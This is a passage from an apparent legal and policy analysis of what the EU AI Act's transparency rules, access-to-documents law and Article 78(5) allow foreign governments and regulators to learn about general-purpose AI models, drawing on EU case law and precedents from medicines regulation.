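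Providers must follow a template that the AI Office issued in July 2025. They give the size of the training data in broad ranges, name the main public datasets, and describe the data they collected from the web, licensed, obtained from users or generated with AI. They must also list the websites that supplied the most data, according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm. For large companies, this means the top 10% of domains by volume of data supplied.

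The entry on AI-generated data may interest foreign governments most. A provider has to name any model on the market whose output it used to train its own. A ministry that suspects a company of copying a rival's model this way would at least have a written statement to check.

The summary is much less precise than the technical documentation. A foreign reader learns roughly how much data the provider used and where most of it came from, but not how the provider selected and filtered it. The template also requires less detail about licensed data, so the terms of a deal with a newspaper publisher can stay private.

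Even the list of websites is open to interpretation. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported confusion over whether providers should apply this requirement, one of the template's most controversial, to each type of content separately or to all of it together, and over how they should measure size. Ranking all content together by size could push most written sources off the list, because video files are far larger than text files.

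The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models released before that date have until August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Some developers complied promptly, including the Swiss institutions behind Apertus, an open model released in September 2025 with a summary alongside it. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) quoted an official who said larger companies had been hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary. The Commission can now fine companies that do not comply, but it does not appear to have said how many have complied.

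### The list of models

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* shows, the paragraph sets no deadline, and the duty is "without prejudice to" the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list.

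The reason is unclear. The list does not depend on the Commission designating models as posing systemic risk, because providers must notify it within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that they will. In May, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the Commission had not yet used its power to designate models. The Commission has also been guarded with journalists about particular models. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that it declined on 11 September to say which model versions were available in the EU.

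Foreign governments would learn little from a list of names of well-known products. They could learn more from the listing of a model still in training, because a provider may have to notify the Commission months before release. They would then know that the company was building something very large, and the proviso on business secrets gives the Commission a reason to delay the listing. A model's absence from the list would not prove that it was small. A provider can argue in its notification that its model should not count as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

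### Short versions of the confidential reports

Measure 10.2 of the Code covers the documents that foreign governments would most like to read. Signatories promise to publish summarised versions of their Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The Code does not specify who decides when publication is necessary, so the signatory will normally make the first judgement. It also sets no deadline for that judgement.

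The signatory may remove from the public version anything that would undermine its safety or security measures, as well as sensitive commercial information, which it may not remove from the version for the Office. It also need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or a summary of its Framework if all its models meet that standard. This exemption should rarely cover a company's most capable new model, which has no obvious equal to compare it with, but it could keep reports on many less capable models unpublished.

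| Subject | What the AI Office receives | What the Code requires signatories to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Definitions, justification and use in decisions | A summary of the Framework, with removals |
| Forecasts of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Estimates with assumptions and uncertainties | No specific requirement |
| Test results | All relevant results, with methods and scoring | A high-level description of the risk assessment results |
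| Test samples | At least five random inputs and outputs per relevant evaluation | No specific requirement |
| Safety measures | All measures and their limitations | A high-level description |
| Protection against theft | The attackers the company expects and all its defences | A high-level description, without details that would help an attacker |
| Reasons for releasing the model | Detailed justification and the conditions under which it would fail | No specific requirement |
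| Development plans | Techniques and assets for the next six months | No specific requirement |
| Serious incidents | Causes, harm and response | No requirement |

The right-hand column is a minimum, and a company may publish more. In the pathogen test example, a summary could satisfy the Code by stating that the model gave novices substantial help when testers removed its safeguards, and that the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. A foreign health ministry would learn that the danger exists, but not necessarily which tasks the testers set, how often the model succeeded or what its answers looked like. Without these details, it could not judge whether the company's conclusion was sound.

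Some companies published frameworks of this kind before the Code existed. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives a fair idea of what companies are willing to disclose, although it was not a summary under Measure 10.2. It defined "High" and "Critical" capability levels for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also described the safeguards required at each level and the internal group that advised OpenAI's leaders. Measure 1.1 requires a Framework to include broadly the same elements, along with dated estimates of when the company's models will reach the next level, which the April 2025 version lacked.

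Independent evaluators can fill some of the gaps. Under Measure 7.4, they keep control over the publication of their own findings, even when a signatory includes their reports in its Model Report. Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, these evaluators may publish within 30 business days unless the risk justifies a longer delay. A signatory could also publish its whole Model Report, since Measure 7.7 allows it to give the Office access through a public link.

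Technical documentation is not public. The Code encourages providers to publish it but does not require them to. Besides the Office, companies that build AI systems on a model can request the parts meant for them and should normally receive them within 14 days. OpenAI accepts such requests through its online form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*. A foreign ministry's software contractor might qualify if it planned to use the model in a product, but it would receive information about how to integrate the model and what its limits are, not the Model Report.

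### Commission decisions

If the European Commission fines a provider or restricts a model, its decision may become the most informative public document, because the Commission would have to explain what went wrong. Article 9 of the Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 lets it set a deadline for companies to identify the business secrets in a decision. This implies that the Commission expects to publish decisions with those secrets removed, although the article does not require it to.

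No such decision exists yet. Some measures would be hard to keep secret even without a published text. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models, and a recall would be obvious to every customer. Under Article 5 of the regulation, the Commission can also order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

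### Asking for the rest

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, residents of member states and companies with a registered office in a member state a right of access to documents held by the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. The institutions may also grant access to others. Applicants do not have to give a reason, so a foreign embassy could ask a law firm in Brussels to apply without mentioning its client.

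The applicant's identity makes little difference, because releasing a document to one person in effect releases it to everyone. The Commission cannot make an applicant under this regulation promise to keep the document secret. The applicant may post it online, and the Commission could hardly refuse the next person who asked for it. Officials must therefore consider the harm that any possible reader could do, so a biosecurity researcher with an excellent reason to see the pathogen test has no better claim to it than a foreign intelligence service.

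The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend the period by another 15. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider by making a "confirmatory application". The applicant can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the refusal, or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions but cannot annul a refusal.

Documents that companies have sent to the Commission fall within the regulation, and a Model Report would too. But Measure 7.7 requires signatories only to provide "access" to the report. If officials read it on the provider's server and never kept a copy, the Commission might argue that it did not hold the document.

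Article 78's duty of secrecy does not remove the right of access, but the regulation has its own exceptions. The Commission must refuse a request if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations, even if there is a competing public interest in disclosure. The details of the pathogen test would probably fall under public security. The exception for international relations is more likely to cover the Office's correspondence with foreign regulators.

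EU courts give the institutions wide discretion over international relations. In *Sison* (2007), the Court of Justice upheld the Council's refusal to release the documents behind its decision to put Jose Maria Sison, a Filipino communist leader living in the Netherlands, on an EU terrorism list. The Council had also refused to name the states that supplied some of those documents. The Commission could use this precedent to avoid saying which governments it exchanges AI information with.

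The Commission can also refuse access to protect commercial interests or the purpose of investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

### Can the Commission refuse without reading the document?

Normally the Commission must examine each document and explain how its release would cause harm. For some kinds of file, the courts have allowed it to presume harm instead. In *EnBW* (2014), a German energy company wanted the Commission's file on a cartel so that it could claim damages. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could presume that disclosure would harm both the companies' commercial interests and its own investigations. An applicant can rebut the presumption for a particular document or show an overriding public interest, but both are difficult without having seen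 the file.

In *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), by contrast, the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release most of a clinical study report on a muscular dystrophy drug. The manufacturer had argued that the whole report was presumptively confidential. The Court held that an institution may examine a document individually even where a presumption of confidentiality might be available, and that a company that objects must explain specifically how releasing each passage would harm it. The judgment helps an agency that wants to publish, but is less useful to an applicant whose request the Commission has refused.

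The closest parallel to a Model Report is a risk assessment by the social media platform X. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, very large platforms must assess the risks they create, send a report to the Commission and later publish it. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) describes how an attempt to obtain X's first report ended in stalemate.

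A journalist asked the Commission for the report in September 2023, about two weeks after X had submitted it. The Commission refused the request in November, citing X's commercial interests, and the journalist asked it to reconsider. In December the Commission opened a formal investigation into X. When it answered the journalist's second request in June 2024, it also relied on that investigation and on a general presumption that everything in the file was confidential. X published a redacted version of the report in November 2024, but the journalist still wanted the missing parts.

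In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission compared these investigations to competition cases. In both, it has similar powers, must protect professional secrecy, and can give only the parties access to the file. It argued that early release would deny a platform its right to remove confidential passages before publication. It also regarded the public's interest in checking X's compliance as a private interest.

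The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, rejected all of this. In November 2025 she recommended that the Commission examine the report individually, including the passages that X had redacted. The Commission would not do so, and in May 2026 she closed the case with a finding of maladministration. She reasoned that a platform cannot expect a whole report to stay secret when the law requires the platform to publish it, and that the Commission can consult the platform about sensitive passages. She also doubted that disclosure would damage trust between platforms and the Commission, since the law obliges platforms to cooperate. The finding does not bind the Commission, and no court has ruled on the refusal.

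Anjinho's reasoning is persuasive for X's report but weaker for a Model Report. The AI Act does not require providers to publish their risk assessments, and Measure 10.2 is a conditional promise in a voluntary code. Her point about trust is also weaker here, because a company that feared disclosure could leave the Code and satisfy the Commission in a way that reveals less. Regulation 2026/1755 limits access to the case file to the accused provider and its advisers. Access was similarly limited in the competition cases where the courts accepted a presumption.

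An applicant could still make a reasonable case for parts of a Model Report. Anjinho saw a growing public interest in timely information about the risks of online platforms, partly because AI tools are developing quickly. That argument applies at least as well to AI models. The applicant would do better to request particular sections than the whole report, such as the reasons for releasing the model.

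Applying before the Commission opens proceedings might also help, because it would then have no formal investigation to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic's replies about the July break-ins are not currently part of a formal investigation. But the Commission decides on the facts at the time it answers, and in X's case it opened an investigation while the journalist was waiting.

### Requests so far

No request for a Framework or a Model Report appears to have become public, and the Ombudsman does not appear to have decided a case about one. Some people may still have made requests, because applicants often write to the Commission privately.

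The known requests to the AI Office and its parent department concern policymaking. Gorwa's *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'* is a request for the responses to a public consultation, and the online record does not show whether the Commission released them. In December 2025, another researcher requested lists of participants, workshop minutes and feedback forms showing how outside experts had drafted the Code. The Commission extended its deadline, missed it, and in February 2026 proposed limiting the request to 15 documents. The researcher objected that this was too few, and the Commission later sent several batches of attachments. If requests for minutes take this long, a contested request for a Model Report could easily take longer than the model stays on the market.

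The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, concerns the organisations that write technical standards for the Act, not the AI Office's files on companies.

Model information may also become public through national governments, because each has its own freedom of information rules. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request concerning EU legislation* describes a dispute over papers from Thorn, an American organisation that develops software to detect child sexual abuse material. The Commission withheld them to protect Thorn's commercial interests, although much of the information was general or Thorn had already published it. National authorities then released the documents under their own rules, but the Commission still maintained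 that disclosure would harm Thorn. Article 78 binds national authorities that receive model information, so they should be more careful with a Model Report. But if one of them released a passage, foreign governments could read it even if the Commission withheld its own copy.

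## When may confidential information go to a foreign regulator?

A foreign government that wants more than the published material can ask for it under Article 78(5) of the AI Act. The paragraph lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with a third country, meaning a country outside the EU, on five conditions:

- the exchange is necessary;
- it complies with relevant provisions of international and trade agreements;
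- the recipient is a regulatory authority;
- the sender has concluded a confidentiality arrangement, an agreement that protects shared secrets, with the other side;
- the arrangement guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

No EU court appears to have interpreted the paragraph, and Recital 167, which explains the rest of Article 78, mentions cooperation only at "Union and national level". Lawyers therefore have to rely on the wording, the drafting history and judgments about other EU laws, mostly competition law. On the most natural reading, a foreign regulator could receive parts of a Model Report under an arrangement that the Council of the EU had approved, but an AI security institute (a government body that tests advanced models) could not if it had no regulatory powers.

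### From Article 70(4) to Article 78(5)

The clause is older than the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It began as Article 70(4) of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which did not provide for an AI Office or include a chapter on such models. The drafters presumably imagined product regulators exchanging information about a faulty AI system. Their text already required that the exchange be necessary, that the recipient be a regulatory authority, and that an arrangement guarantee adequate confidentiality.

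During the negotiations, the legislators added the phrase "in accordance with relevant provisions of international and trade agreements". It appears in a compromise text reproduced in Algolia's *Article 70*, which does not identify the institution that proposed it. The clause became Article 78(5) without further change. Because Chapter V refers to the whole of Article 78, the clause also covers Model Reports.

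### Discretion, necessity and adequacy

The word "may" leaves the decision to whoever holds the information. A foreign regulator that meets every condition still has no right to a document, and the Commission could refuse because it gets too little in return. "Exchange" suggests that the drafters expected information to flow both ways, but it would be odd if the Commission could not send a report because the other side had nothing to send back at the time.

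Each member state has the same power as the Commission. National authorities will usually have little model information to send, since they receive it only in limited circumstances, but Article 78(5) does not require them to ask the AI Office before sending it abroad. The duty to consult in Article 78(3) does not clearly cover the Office either, because the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires consultation only of "the originating national competent authority", and the Office is not one. A government that passed on the Office's information without asking might breach its general treaty duty to cooperate sincerely with the EU institutions, but that duty is a less certain safeguard than an express rule.

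It is also unclear whether one sender can rely on another's arrangement. The paragraph refers to third countries with which "they have concluded" arrangements, and "they" could mean the Commission and the member states collectively. The safer reading is that each sender must be a party to the arrangement it relies on, because otherwise Germany could send documents on terms that only Portugal had negotiated.

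The sender also decides, at least initially, whether an exchange is necessary. Article 78(5) does not specify the purpose, which could be to get a foreign regulator's help with a Commission investigation or to support the foreign regulator's own work. Article 78(2) limits authorities' requests to "strictly necessary" data, but paragraph 5 omits "strictly", so the test as worded is stricter for requesting information than for sending it abroad.

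A good request would state the regulator's task, identify the passages it needs, and explain why it cannot get the same information from the public summary or the provider. A regulator investigating a death that involved the model could do this fairly easily, but one that wanted to keep up with the technology could not.

The phrase about international and trade agreements probably means that an exchange must respect any rules on trade secrets in those agreements. A provider might argue that a treaty must authorise the exchange, but the separate requirement of a confidentiality arrangement would then add little.

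The Commission could meet this condition by writing a legal analysis before the transfer. The analysis would have to cover the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which requires members to protect undisclosed business information, and any bilateral trade agreement with rules on source code. A provider might struggle to challenge the analysis, because EU courts rarely let companies rely directly on World Trade Organization rules. In *Fediol* (1989), the Court of Justice allowed it where an EU law referred to specific provisions of a trade agreement. Article 78(5) refers only to "relevant provisions", which may not be specific enough.

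Adequacy is the vaguest condition. Under EU data protection law, the Commission formally decides whether a third country protects personal data adequately, and in *Schrems* (2015) the Court of Justice interpreted "adequate" to mean essentially equivalent to protection in the EU. The AI Act has no comparable procedure, so the sender makes its own assessment. A provider's lawyers would certainly ask a court to apply the *Schrems* standard to the company's secrets, but the court might not agree.

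A convincing assessment would need to cover foreign law as well as the text of the arrangement. The sender would have to know whether the recipient's staff face penalties for leaks, whether freedom of information law exempts the documents, and whether the country's parliament or intelligence services could demand them. The sender would also want the recipient to promise to delete the material, because the Commission cannot erase a copy held in another country. If the EU had classified any of the material, its rules on sharing classified information would also apply.

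### Who counts as a regulatory authority?

The AI Act does not define "regulatory authority". The closest comparison is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, published in November 2024, four months after the AI Act. Springlex's *Article 63 Confidentiality* reproduces that law's version of the clause, which differs from the AI Act's in several ways.

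| | AI Act, Article 78 | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 63 |
|---|---|---|
| What may go abroad | "Confidential information" | "Sensitive information" |
| Who may receive it | "Regulatory authorities" | "Relevant authorities" |
| What the arrangement must guarantee | An adequate level of confidentiality | An adequate level of protection |
| International and trade agreements | The exchange must comply with relevant provisions | No such condition |
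| Disclosing what a national authority shared in confidence | The holder must consult that authority | The holder needs that authority's agreement |

A foreign cybersecurity agency that only gives technical advice could easily be a "relevant" authority, but it is doubtful that it would be a "regulatory" one. The same doubt applies to AI security institutes, many of which test models by agreement with companies and cannot order them to do anything.

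Such an institute could argue that the clause exists to protect secrets, and that a testing body with strict secrecy rules protects them as well as a regulator does. The institute might also make better use of a Model Report than a regulator with no technical staff. The drafters cannot have meant to exclude AI security institutes in 2021, because governments only began to set them up in 2023.

The wording counts against it, though. The legislators had both terms available in 2024 and kept the narrower one in the AI Act. This is not conclusive, since they negotiated the two laws separately and may not have compared them. But "regulatory" must exclude some public bodies, most obviously those with no power to regulate. The sender can also use a regulator's legal tasks to judge what information is necessary, whereas a research body could find almost any part of a Model Report useful.

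Whether a body counts as a regulator should depend on its powers, not its name. If a government gave its AI institute the power to demand information or block a release, the institute would probably qualify. An institute without such powers might still receive the report from a regulator in its own country. The confidentiality arrangement would have to allow this onward transfer, and the Commission would need to explain convincingly why it was not evading Article 78(5).

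International organisations have a weaker case for receiving confidential information than the institutes, because the recipient must be an authority "of" a third country. The EU's regulation on BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, covers cooperation with both third countries and international organisations, so the legislators know how to include such organisations. Article 78(5) allows "multilateral" arrangements, so several governments could sign a single text, perhaps negotiated within an international organisation. The documents would still have to go to the governments' regulators and not to the organisation's secretariat.

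A dispute over BEREC also tested the meaning of "third country". According to *The Court annuls the Commission's decision allowing Kosovo to participate* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), Spain, which does not recognise Kosovo, objected to Kosovo's telecoms regulator taking part in BEREC. The Court held that "third country" means the same as "third state", but that the EU could treat Kosovo as one without infringing international law. A regulator in Taiwan might try to rely on this judgment, but the Court referred to an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on Kosovo's declaration of independence, and Taiwan has no equivalent.

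### Can the Commission make the arrangement itself?

The quickest way to meet the requirement would be an administrative arrangement, a working agreement between the Commission's services and a foreign authority. The Commission tried something similar with the American competition authorities in 1991, when Leon Brittan, one of its vice-presidents, signed an agreement under which the two sides would notify each other of cases, exchange information and coordinate enforcement.

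In *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), France argued before the European Court of Justice that only the Council could conclude such an agreement. The Commission replied that the agreement was administrative and that a breach would lead only to its termination. The Court disagreed. It held that the agreement bound the European Community, the EU's predecessor, which could be liable for a breach. It also held that the Commission's power to apply competition law to companies did not give it the power to conclude a treaty on competition law.

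The Commission had also relied on past practice. According to the Advocate General's opinion, available on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, the Commission cited 25 instances of cooperation with non-member countries, 18 of them through exchanges of letters. The Court answered that practice could not override the treaty.

The 1991 agreement did not oblige either side to share secrets that its own law protected. After the judgment, the Commission asked the Council to approve the agreement. The Commission's *COM (94) 430 final* (1994) suggested that a later, "more ambitious agreement" might cover confidential information. If the Commission needed the Council's approval for this limited agreement, it would be hard to argue that the AI Office could sign a binding agreement on Model Reports by itself.

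A non-binding text does not avoid the problem entirely. In 2013 the Commission signed a non-binding addendum in which Switzerland agreed to negotiate a contribution of 45 million Swiss francs for Croatia, which had just joined the EU. The Council had authorised the talks and did not object to the amount. In *Council v Commission* (2016), the European Court of Justice nevertheless annulled the Commission's decision to sign. The Court reasoned that signing even a non-binding agreement with a third country requires a judgement about the EU's interests, which is for the Council to make. The Council's approval of the negotiations was not enough, because nobody could know the final text in advance.

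The Council's lawyers interpret this judgment broadly. In the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), they concluded that the Council must authorise both the opening of negotiations and the signature for every non-binding instrument whose content involves the EU, even if it is presented as the work of a single institution or service. An exchange of letters between the AI Office and a foreign regulator would fit that description. The lawyers were interpreting a case their own institution had just won, but the Commission at least accepted the need for a procedure. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017) records that the institutions agreed on administrative arrangements to give the Council the texts in good time.

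The Commission could still make a reasonable case for signing alone. Article 78(5) assumes that the Commission concludes confidentiality arrangements, and the Council approved that wording when it adopted the AI Act. The paragraph uses "agreements" for treaties and "arrangements" for confidentiality, which suggests that a confidentiality arrangement can be less formal than a treaty. In the Kosovo case, the Court ruled against the Commission because the BEREC regulation gave BEREC and its office the power to draw up working arrangements with foreign regulators, but Article 78(5) names the Commission.

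These points show that an arrangement need not be a treaty, but they do not overcome the 2016 judgment. If the Council's approval of particular negotiations did not cover the resulting text, its approval of a general clause in 2024 is unlikely to cover an arrangement with a country the clause does not name. Choosing which countries may read companies' research plans is also plainly a policy decision. The Commission would do best to obtain the Council's approval before signing a non-binding arrangement, and to let the Council conclude any binding one.

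A non-binding arrangement may also fall short because it must "guarantee" adequate confidentiality, and a promise that the other side can break without legal consequences is hardly a guarantee on its own. The recipient's domestic law could provide the guarantee, for instance by making it a crime to disclose documents from foreign regulators. The arrangement would then mainly record which law applied and what the two sides expected of each other. If the country had no such law, the Commission would probably need a binding agreement.

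If the Commission signed without approval, the Council or a member state could ask the Court to annul its decision. Annulment might not stop the exchanges at once. In past annulments, the Court kept the Swiss addendum in effect until a new decision replaced the old one, and gave BEREC up to six months to make new arrangements with Kosovo's regulator. Annulment also would not retrieve a Model Report that had already been sent.

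### Does the provider get a say?

Article 78(5) does not mention the provider, so it gives the provider no basis for vetoing an exchange. Regulators in other fields often ask a company to consent to an exchange, which makes the process easier. But requiring consent would let a company under investigation in two countries decide what the two regulators could tell each other.

A right to be heard has much better support. Under *AKZO Chemie*, the Commission must hear a company and give it a chance to go to court before giving the company's documents to a complainant. Stuart notes in a case summary, *Akzo Chemie BV and Akzo Chemie UK Ltd. v. Commission*, that the Commission did not tell Akzo about the disclosure until four days after sending the documents.

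In *Samenwerkende Elektriciteits-Produktiebedrijven (SEP) NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), the European Court of Justice extended this rule to public authorities, which counts against any argument by the Commission that the rule does not cover a foreign regulator. SEP, a Dutch electricity company, had bought gas from Norway's Statoil, and the Commission demanded the contract for a competition investigation. SEP feared that the Commission would pass the contract to the Dutch government. The Dutch state owned, directly or indirectly, half of Gasunie, which was SEP's main gas supplier and Statoil's rival, and a minister had to approve the main decisions on Gasunie's sales policy.

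Dutch officials had a duty to keep the contract secret. The European Court of Justice found that this did not protect SEP effectively, because officials who had read Statoil's terms could not forget them when dealing with Gasunie's prices. SEP still had to give the contract to the Commission. But before sending it to the Dutch authorities despite a relevant objection, the Commission had to adopt a reasoned decision that SEP could challenge.

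Much the same could happen with AI. A government might own shares in a national AI company, pay for its data centres or buy its models for the army. If that government's regulator received a Model Report listing the techniques a foreign rival planned to use over the next six months, it could comply fully with the confidentiality arrangement and still advise the government differently because of what it had read.

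The Commission should generally notify a provider before sending its documents to a foreign regulator. It would have good reason to shorten or postpone notice in exceptional cases, for example if the provider might destroy evidence after learning that two regulators were comparing its answers. The Commission could point out that Article 78(5) already requires a guarantee of adequate confidentiality, but this safeguard does not justify a general practice of notifying providers afterwards.

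Sharing information with a recipient outside the EU arguably calls for more care than sharing it with the Dutch ministry did. In a 1996 case available on the legal database BAILII, the EU's lower court treated a Commission letter that let companies use confidential documents before national courts as a decision that could be challenged. EU law requires national courts to cooperate with the Commission, which can normally expect them to protect secrets. A foreign regulator has no such duty unless the sharing arrangement creates one.

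The duty in *SEP* arose because the company had objected to disclosure to particular authorities. A provider that wants notice would therefore do better to name in its Model Report the kinds of foreign authority that should not see the report, and explain why, than to rely on a standard "confidential" stamp. If the Commission still decided to send the report, the provider could ask the EU courts to suspend and annul the decision.

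### What may the recipient use it for?

The AI Office collects information to supervise providers under the AI Act, whereas a foreign regulator would usually want it in order to apply its own law. Article 78(5) neither permits nor forbids that change of purpose.

Competition law gives the provider its best argument for a narrow reading. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, which it later discussed in *SEP*, the European Court of Justice held that professional secrecy prevents authorities from using information for a reason other than the one for which they obtained it. National authorities could not rely on the Commission's documents as evidence in their own competition cases. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v Commission* (1979), the case that began with Stanley Adams's documents, the Court explained that such limits help the Commission collect information as widely as possible, because companies trust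 it to keep their secrets.

On the other hand, an exchange clause would achieve little if the recipient could use the information only to help the EU, because foreign regulators would have no reason to sign such an arrangement. The legislators also included an express limit on use in Article 75a but not in Article 78(5).

The most defensible position lies between the two. A recipient should be able to use the information for a task similar to the Office's, such as assessing the same model's safety, but the arrangement should exclude other uses, such as tax, immigration, trade policy or intelligence. Using the information as evidence in foreign court proceedings would need express permission, and probably a new hearing for the provider.

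Even a well-drafted limit would be imperfect. In the Spanish case, the Court accepted that national authorities need not suffer "acute amnesia" about what they had read, and could treat it as a reason to open their own investigation. Similarly, a foreign regulator that read about the pathogen test could demand the underlying data from the provider under its own law. The Commission should assume this will happen whenever it sends a report to a country where the provider does business.

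### Documents from a formal case

Article 9 of the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 prohibits the Commission from disclosing confidential information that it obtained for formal proceedings, "unless otherwise provided for" in the AI Act or in Article 8 of the regulation. For sharing with foreign regulators, the question is whether Article 78(5) of the AI Act provides such an exception. The Article 9 prohibition does not cover a Model Report sent in the ordinary course of supervision.

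A provider could argue that Article 78(5) does not allow the Commission to share documents protected by Article 9 with foreign regulators. Article 78(5) gives the Commission a general discretion, whereas Article 9 protects a particular class of documents, and an exception to secrecy should be clear. The regulation also sets out in detail how an accused company's advisers may see the file, but it does not mention foreign regulators.

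The Commission has the better argument. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows exchanges of confidential information that Article 9 would otherwise prevent. The regulation is also an implementing measure that the Commission adopted under the Act, so it could not remove a power that the Act grants. Article 9 therefore does not appear to prevent these exchanges with foreign regulators.

The week of notice may not apply to a transfer under Article 78(5), however. The information stays confidential in the recipient's hands, so the Commission need not find that it was never confidential or that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. If the notice doesn't apply, the provider would have to rely on *AKZO* and *SEP* to be heard. The Commission could avoid this dispute by giving a week's notice anyway.

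### Three requests for the same report

Suppose that three foreign bodies ask the Commission for information from the Model Report containing the pathogen test. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government but does not regulate companies, wants the full report to help design its own biological tests. Assume that the EU and Britain have a suitable confidentiality arrangement, so that only the Institute's role and purpose are at issue. The second body is an imaginary AI regulator in a country whose confidentiality arrangement the Council has approved. It suspects that the provider concealed the test from it, and asks for the results and an account of the safeguards. The third is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates generative AI services. It asks for the full report but has no confidentiality arrangement with the EU.

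| Condition | Britain's AI Security Institute | Regulator with an arrangement | Chinese regulator without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's discretion | It may refuse | It may refuse | It may refuse |
| Necessity | Plausible for the test methods, weak for the full report | Strong for the results and safeguards | Weak for the full report |
| International and trade agreements | The Commission must check them | The Commission must check them | The Commission must check them |
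| Regulatory authority | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Confidentiality arrangement | Assumed | Yes | No |
| Adequate confidentiality | Depends on the assumed arrangement and British law | Probably, if local law supports the arrangement | No arrangement to assess |
| Likely answer | No | Yes, in part | No |

The British request is the most frustrating of the three. The institute may have more relevant expertise than either of the other two bodies, and the Commission may trust it more. The main obstacle would disappear if Britain gave the institute regulatory powers. A British regulator could also request the report in its own name, but only if it needed the report for its own work. The Commission should not send the report to a regulator merely so that the regulator can pass it to the institute.

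For the regulator with an arrangement, the Commission would mainly have to decide which material to send. It could justify sending the test results, the scoring method and the description of the safeguards, since these would show whether the provider had told the regulator the truth. It could not easily justify sending the development plans for the next six months. It should invite the provider to comment on the proposed extract and, if the provider objects, adopt a reasoned decision before sending anything. If the Office held no copy of the report, it could send only its own notes, which would need the same protection.

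Public security is another reason to be selective about what the Commission shares. Even a trustworthy regulator might not need the model's actual answers, so the Commission could send the success rates and let a few of the regulator's experts inspect the samples in Brussels. Article 78(5) would still apply, because showing a confidential document to a foreign official discloses it just as sending it would.

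The Chinese request does not meet the requirement for a confidentiality arrangement, so the Commission could not use Article 78(5) to send the Model Report, even if the matter were urgent. If the Commission learned that the model was helping someone plan an attack in China, it could send a warning that contained no confidential information, or ask the provider to contact the Chinese authorities directly.

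The EU could in theory conclude an arrangement with China, but it would be harder to show that the arrangement guaranteed adequate confidentiality, because China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The *SEP* problem would also be acute, given the Chinese state's interest in its own AI companies.

A member state might judge the risk differently. If it had its own arrangement with Beijing and held part of the report, it could claim the same power as the Commission to send that part. If the Commission thought the protection inadequate, it could take the state to the Court of Justice, but the Chinese regulator might already have read the material by then.

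## How does the EU share company secrets abroad in other fields?

Medicines regulators in the EU and the United States have exchanged companies' confidential information since 2003, so they have a much longer record than anyone working on AI. Competition authorities usually need a company's permission before sharing its confidential information. The EU also cooperates with foreign governments on dangerous consumer products and online platforms, but that cooperation mostly excludes company secrets.

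### Medicines

The European Commission and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, agreed on confidentiality arrangements with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 2003. After seven years, the two agencies were satisfied enough to extend them indefinitely, according to EMA's *European Medicines Agency and U.S. Food and Drug Administration extend confidentiality arrangements* (2010). EMA's *Confidentiality arrangements* describes the shared information as "unredacted" and lists applications for approval, inspection reports and data on side effects, among other things, which make up a large part of what a drug company tells either regulator.

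An implementation plan published by the FDA set out how officials would use this permission. The two sides took another year to agree on the plan and later updated it. Officials were to exchange lists of applications every quarter and hold regular calls on subjects such as cancer drugs and vaccines. They had 24 hours to answer an urgent request, four working days for an expedited one and two weeks for a standard one. Each organisation also named a contact to keep track of the exchanges.

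A company's consent matters mainly when someone wants to publish the information. In its current commitment, signed in 2017, the FDA promises not to disclose what it receives unless the owner agrees in writing or the EU side confirms that the information is no longer secret. The commitment does not require the EU to ask the company before sending a document. Under an arrangement with the World Health Organization, however, some exchanges may need the company's prior authorisation, according to EU officials quoted in BioPharma-Reporter's *EC, EU and WHO share 'need to know' private drug data* (2015).

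For a long time the FDA could not send the EU full inspection reports, because they contained trade secrets. The US Congress changed the law in July 2012. Under the amended statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA may share trade secrets with a foreign government on these conditions:

- The health secretary or the FDA's Commissioner has certified that the government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect them.
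- The government has promised in writing to keep them secret until the company permits disclosure or the United States declares a relevant public health emergency.
- For inspection reports, the government could have obtained the information itself and will use it only for civil regulatory purposes.
- Other trade secrets may go abroad only for an investigation, or to prompt one, when a drug could well cause serious harm or death.

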